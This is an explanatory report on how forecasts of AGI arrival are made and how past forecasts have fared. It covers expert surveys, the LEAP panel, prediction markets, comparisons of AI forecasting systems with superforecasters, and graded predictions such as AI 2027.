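Models that forecast when AGI will arrive use numbers that nobody has measured, such as the time horizon an AI would need before it could replace a programmer, so people have to estimate them by judgement. Other forecasters ask people for the date directly. Either way, forecasters have to choose whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine answers that disagree.

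The method used to combine experts' answers can change the result a great deal. Suppose five experts put the chance of some event at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 50%. The median is 3% and the average is 12%. The fifth expert's answer contributes ten of the twelve percentage points in the average, but the median would be the same if that expert had said 5%. A minister who hears that "experts say 12%" would probably assume that most of them gave an answer near 12%, when none did.

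### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023 the team collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The team had run very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, which gave them that person's probability for every year in between. They averaged all the curves. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

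The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, which people often wrongly describe as the median researcher's answer. The 10% chance by 2027 is also an average, so a typical researcher need not have given that figure. The average would be the same if a fifth of the respondents said 50% and everyone else said zero.

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. The results also depend on which researchers answer, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to reach the milestone 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. Respondents may also have overrated the difficulty of their own work. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, the areas where AI has since advanced fastest.

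### How wording changes the answer

The 2047 date comes from 1,714 respondents who considered every *task*. Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The averaged curve for occupations reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

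An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. Yet the two dates have been more than 60 years apart in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but suggest several possible reasons. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and picturing real jobs may make people think of more obstacles. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A government that planned its safety rules around 2047 and its retraining programmes around 2116 would be using two dates for nearly the same event.

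A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability ("in how many years will the chance be 50%?"), and the other half estimated the probability after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

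The way a question is asked can have a far larger effect on estimates for very unlikely events. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

Question wording distorts comparisons over time less, as long as it stays the same. The task date had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, but between the 2022 and 2023 surveys it moved from 2060 to 2047, and the occupation date moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, and researchers very likely came to expect faster progress in response, even if neither date is very reliable on its own.

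### A standing panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month to track how opinion changes as new models appear, which a survey every few years can't show policymakers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. The researchers recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone takes part in every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 97 from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 from industry.

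Panellists write out their reasons and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. For most quantities they give three values: a median, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The researchers usually report the middle expert's median, but experts can disagree widely. The middle expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. On questions where panellists could express their own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from that uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

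The panel consists of experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, so it is a good guide to the advice a government would get. But prominent experts aren't necessarily good forecasters. The mix of professions seems to matter less, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. The superforecasters, who earned their reputation on other subjects, also mostly agreed with the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts had.

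Asking the same people again ensures that a change in the result doesn't come from a change in who answered. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on wave 8, which repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how quickly AI advanced over those nine months, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

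### LEAP's date for AGI

In Wave 8, the organisers also asked about AGI, which they defined as a commercially available system that exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

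The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, because the 50% forecast depends on a condition that itself has an 80% probability. The unconditional chance by 2039 is about 20%. It reaches 50% around 2057, when a straight line between the reported points puts the conditional probability at 62.5%. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date are probably different people. Even so, it would be wrong to report that "experts give a 50% chance of AGI by 2050", because leaving out the condition makes the forecast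 look about seven years earlier than it is.

The definition also makes the forecast date later, because it excludes a system that outperforms most professionals in all but a few occupations, or one that does everything at ten times the cost of a person. The panel gave much earlier dates for milestones that are easier to check. The median expert expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

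### Questions that the panel itself will settle

No instrument can detect AGI, so a forecasting question about it has to specify who will decide whether it has arrived. LEAP's organisers gave that role to the panellists. Using a panel's judgement makes it possible to score forecasts, and reward accurate ones, on matters for which there are no official statistics. But forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Experts might take years to agree that a system qualifies, or might raise their standards as they get used to what AI can do. A question that runs until 2100 also depends on a panel whose future members are unknown.

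Such questions are also easy to misreport. In the first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The average answers were 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted a share of votes, which is different from the probability of the scenario, just as expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

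Different beliefs can produce the same expected vote share. Suppose one expert sees a 25% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if that happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.25 × 90%, or 22.5%. Another expert sees only a 10% chance of such progress, but expects the same 90% to choose the scenario if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, which is also 22.5%. Nobody can recover the probabilities from the shares alone. Some respondents may also have given their own probabilities instead of expected vote shares, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

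Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error, and the blogger titotal helped persuade the organisers of it. By early December 2025, the organisers had corrected both the paper and the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in wave 8 doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the probability of a defined event, that more than half of the panel will agree.

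Critics also objected that the scenarios included no option for progress slower than the "slow" one, in which AI handled about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. One of the paper's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so the slow option also covered slower futures, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means that a vote for "slow" can come from someone who expects almost no progress or someone who expects quite a lot.

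### Prediction platforms and markets

Anyone can join a forecasting platform, so the people who answer a question are those who find it interesting. On Metaculus, they enter probabilities or ranges and earn points for accuracy. The site combines their forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Unlike survey results, this estimate can respond to news within hours.

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, participants trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract trades at 30 cents, people usually read the price as meaning that traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. Someone confident that the chance is 50% would expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders with more money and more confidence therefore have more influence on the price, whether or not they know more.

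Prediction market prices are less reliable as estimates of probability when the event is distant. At an interest rate of 4%, a payment of $1 at the end of 2040 is worth about 58 cents today. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, a trader who is certain that AGI will arrive by then has no reason to pay more than 58 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. That price would understate the trader's probability by about 42 percentage points.

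Prediction markets and forecasting platforms do well on questions that have already resolved. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million such questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. This is good evidence of calibration on ordinary questions, but it shows little about the accuracy of forecasts of AGI dates, because none of those questions has resolved.

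A government can also pay for a team of superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that sells their services, assigns at least 16 to a typical question and has them discuss it and update their forecasts. The company's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares them with a prediction market. On the eve of the election, their Brier score across 16 races was 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. But Democrats did well across the country, and Senate races tend to swing together, so the four wins may reflect a single good guess.

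Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to compare because their methods differ. In late 2026, the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of "general AI" was April 2030, two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median from that spring. Metaculus users are self-selected enthusiasts, while LEAP's organisers picked established experts. Metaculus asks when a system will pass a set of tests, while LEAP asks when most of a panel will agree that AI outperforms professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. The Metaculus estimate also came half a year later, after fast progress in AI. The gap therefore doesn't show that either group is badly wrong about the technology.

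### How AI systems make forecasts

Since about 2024, researchers and start-ups have been building AI systems that forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. In the system built by the company Cassi, models first break a question into smaller ones and write search queries. The system collects articles and filters out those that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

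Simpler systems can work quite well. Metaculus runs bots that search the news, answer the same prompt five times and combine the results. The prompt, about 30 lines long, tells the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and what could lead to a yes or a no answer. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

The main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes how the agent built by Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He also says that AI systems can't open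 some web pages, sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

AI systems are also much cheaper than people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer. With an AI system, a ministry could ask hundreds of its own questions and repeat them every week. Someone would still have to write the questions well, because in trials by Good Judgment, AI-written questions relied on data that didn't exist, had ambiguous resolution criteria and missed the political context.

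### The claim that AI matches superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from "market" questions taken from forecasting platforms. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on one AI system, reported results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The institute was more cautious at first. Early in 2026, its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's worth of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up around November that year.

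It took until July for systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind to become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate overall as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure was 14%. The test therefore failed to find a difference, but a small one could still exist. The Forecasting Research Institute considers parity better supported than an AI lead.

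Good Judgment disputed the claim within weeks. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the main objections in its *Not So Fast* are factual. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams of forecasters beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark collected an average of about eight forecasts per question under severe time pressure, half the company's usual minimum number.

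The superforecasters and the newest AI systems have also answered entirely different questions. ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, which is sound in principle because everyone's results on a question give some indication of how hard it was. But the comparison between 2024 and 2026 depends on a chain of statistical adjustments, which the institute warns becomes less reliable over time.

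The test favours the humans partly because it uses the median forecast of several superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that it was unfair to compare this median with a single model. That objection is weaker now that the leading systems also combine several models.

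Copying is a more serious problem for the market questions. ForecastBench gave some models the current market price along with the question, and the forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the same number. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done better than repeating the price they received. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse. None did reliably better after he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

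A tie at that level is little evidence of who has better judgement, since a program that copied the market price would score about the same. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat the price either. Where a busy market exists, its price may therefore already be as good as any forecast an official could get from an AI or a superforecaster. AI forecasters are most useful for questions on which nobody is trading, and the market half of the benchmark can't test those.

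### The live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids most of these problems. Metaculus selects ten professional forecasters for their track record, and they answer the same new questions as the bots. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. They have three days to answer, and the bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots may see slightly fresher news. The organisers form a bot team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

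For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and *p* is the probability the professionals gave. A negative score means the professionals did better. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows what each average would mean on a question where the professionals had given the correct answer a 70% probability.

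| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The professionals won all four contests in 2024 and 2025, three of them by more than chance could easily explain. In 2026 the gap almost vanished. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring contest, in which bots and professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. In the summer contest the difference was much smaller than the ordinary variation between questions. These results are better evidence than ForecastBench that AI has caught up, because the human forecasts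 were current and the professionals worked together and answered the same questions as the bots.

The best human forecasters are still slightly ahead of the best individual bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't improve the forecasts. The median of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten, presumably because most of the others were weaker and many made the same mistakes.

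AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI system had won it for the first time. De Neufville regards such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Entrants also answer very different numbers of questions, which makes the rankings hard to interpret. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

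These results come mostly from questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench includes some questions with horizons of up to ten years, but few of those have resolved. An AI that can predict next month's petrol price as well as a professional may have no special insight into what AI will do in 2035, and there is no track record for forecasts that far ahead.

An AI system's forecast may not be an independent opinion either. Good Judgment cites a test in which the Financial Times had an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, but according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. If asked when AGI will arrive, such a system would probably find the Metaculus estimate, the LEAP medians and the AI Futures Project's latest revision, and give a date somewhere among them. An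 official who then listed the AI's forecast beside those three would be counting some of the same opinions twice.

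## How past AI forecasts have turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. Since 2021, researchers have run forecasting contests on narrower questions that can be settled within a few years. Most contest forecasts about capabilities underestimated how quickly AI systems' abilities would improve. Forecasts of how companies, voters and governments would respond have overestimated the response in some cases and underestimated it in others.

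### Early dates for human-level AI

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the years often differed by half a century. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had tended to put it about as far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

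Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they took to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted by profession instead, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. People who choose to work on AGI are presumably more likely to think it is near.

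Only predictions of an early date could have failed by 2012, so the 15 failures don't show that early forecasters were too optimistic on average. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050 can't be checked yet. People who publish a date may also be unusually optimistic. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s seem to have expected human-level AI after 2014. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts does find a bias towards early dates, but still considers such predictions potentially fairly informative.

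Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has held up better than their statistics. Grind is progress from many people's steady work, such as cheaper chips, and is fairly easy to forecast by extending the trend. Insight is a new idea, and when it will come is much harder to predict. For example, the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproven for so long that a proof didn't seem close, but they thought any forecast of when it would be proved would need very wide error bars.

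### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with questions ranging from technology in the following year to the risk of human extinction by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They deliberated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts as well as written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

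By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The MATH benchmark contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
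|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a combined ratio of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved. If a single surprise decided them all, the ratio would be only between two to one and four to one.

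Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, so the superforecasters presumably did relatively better on other subjects. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not sceptical about new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

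Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that the median beat extending the trend. A ministry that wants a forecast for the next two or three years can extend the trend itself, and should ask anyone whose forecast differs to explain why.

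Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best scores by June 2022 to be 12.7% on the MATH benchmark and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were about 50% and 67.5%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Experts did better than skilled forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament but worse in Steinhardt's second contest, so neither group is clearly the better source on AI.

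### The survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 made much more accurate forecasts. The organisers recruited most of them through X and a newsletter, so they were keener on AI than a typical expert panel. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Two tests have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model at about the time the survey opened.

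| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
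| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This second group misjudged how companies would behave, but might have been right about the technology.

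Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting more than three times as much as pollsters found.

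Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The respondents did worse on risk than on test scores, though three forecasts are a very small sample.

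People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected a later date. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests matter. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for either side's timeline. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts on similar topics for the following year, so a second set of results will soon be available.

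### The misses of 2026

The LEAP panel did much worse than AI Digest's respondents. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to Todd, the best score was 53% by the end of 2025.

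Todd sits on the panel, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 94% in September 2026. Most panellists expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the total was already $100 billion in July.

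Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. He chose which forecasts to write about, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the forecasts in his article aren't a neutral sample. But the panel's questions and answers were recorded before the results were known, and he criticizes his own mistaken forecasts as strongly as other people's.

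Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered the next round of Grace and colleagues' survey. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked together on the solution. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

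The researchers' median date of 2054 still left some chance of a solution by 2026. If they thought a solution was equally likely in every year until one arrived, a 50% chance over 30 years implies about 4.5% for the first two. LEAP's median expert had given 60% by 2040, which seems far bolder but implies only about 6% for the first year under the same assumption. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution by the end of the year. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Although the headline dates were years apart, all of these forecasts gave governments similarly low odds for the period that turned out to matter, between about 4.5% and 7%.

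Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One success among many public predictions is little evidence of Schmidt's forecasting skill. The AI systems that now match superforecasters on general questions also failed to predict this progress, perhaps because they draw on what human forecasters write.

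Armstrong and Sotala were right that it would be hard to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. But if developers can now get the insights needed for such proofs by running thousands of agents, progress may be starting to depend more on sustained effort, and the next famous proof may be easier to forecast than earlier ones were.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, counts this as a miss. Another post there, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), says the claim later narrowed to code written at Anthropic. Nobody had specified whose code counted, so it is hard to say how late the prediction was. In May 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AGI would arrive "next year". By early 2026 he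 had moved the date from 2025 to the end of 2026.

A forecaster's predictions aren't good just because one eventually comes true. Anyone who predicts every year that AGI will arrive the next year will be right at some point, if it ever arrives. If AGI arrives in the fifth year, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance each year has an average Brier score of 0.65, where lower is better, compared with 0.16 for one who gave it 20% each year.

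The blog Intelligibberish dismisses AI company leaders' predicted dates as marketing. The leaders do gain from exciting forecasts, but Todd found them only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, with developments they expected in six months typically taking six to 18 months. The blog picked conspicuous failures, and Todd offers a rule of thumb without fully listing the claims behind it. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction can be a year off and still be more accurate than a panel's forecast of a five-year wait. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that LEAP's panel forecast much less progress than the leaders did. On test scores, at least, results have since been between the two forecasts and closer to the leaders'.

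In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast that overestimated the speed of AI progress. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to order and take responsibility for the result. A health ministry that followed his advice would have closed training places because of a forecast about only one of a radiologist's tasks.

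On most measures, AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, not the predicted 85%. A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the top American companies were at most two months apart. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

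The overall grade, about 65% of the predicted pace, depends on how much weight each prediction gets. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so counting all 15 equally raises the average to 75%. The grade for the time horizon depends on which predicted curve is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

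By October 2026, Todd estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. That is a delay of about two to five months after 18 months, which makes AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario, which gave its leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario too.

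### Ranges that were too narrow

Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, tested forecasters before any of their questions had resolved. In late 2024 he asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how high AI would rank in a programming contest. The ranges for that question were so narrow and scattered that no possible result lies inside more than half of them. At least half of the respondents will therefore be wrong about it, when only about 10% should be.

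Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the whole set of questions, which is more telling than a bad result on one question, since even a well-calibrated group can do badly on one. It affected people who expected AGI soon as well as people who thought language models would never be useful. Any of them could have avoided it by giving a wider range.

The respondents to AI Digest's survey did better. They could add 80% ranges to their forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI counted how many of those ranges contained the result. The share averaged about 77% across seven questions, close to the ideal of 80%, though it was 87% for SWE-Bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. The respondents probably did better partly because they were forecasting only a year ahead. Fewer than half of them gave ranges, and those who did may have been the more careful ones.

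Forecasts without probabilities are even harder to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Whether a 48% success rate is good depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made, and the report gave no probabilities.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

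Todd attributes his own errors largely to his choice of trend. When he made his forecasts in early 2025, progress had recently sped up, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. His choice was reasonable because, if both trends are equally likely, the halfway point gives the smallest expected squared error, although it will be wrong whichever trend continues.

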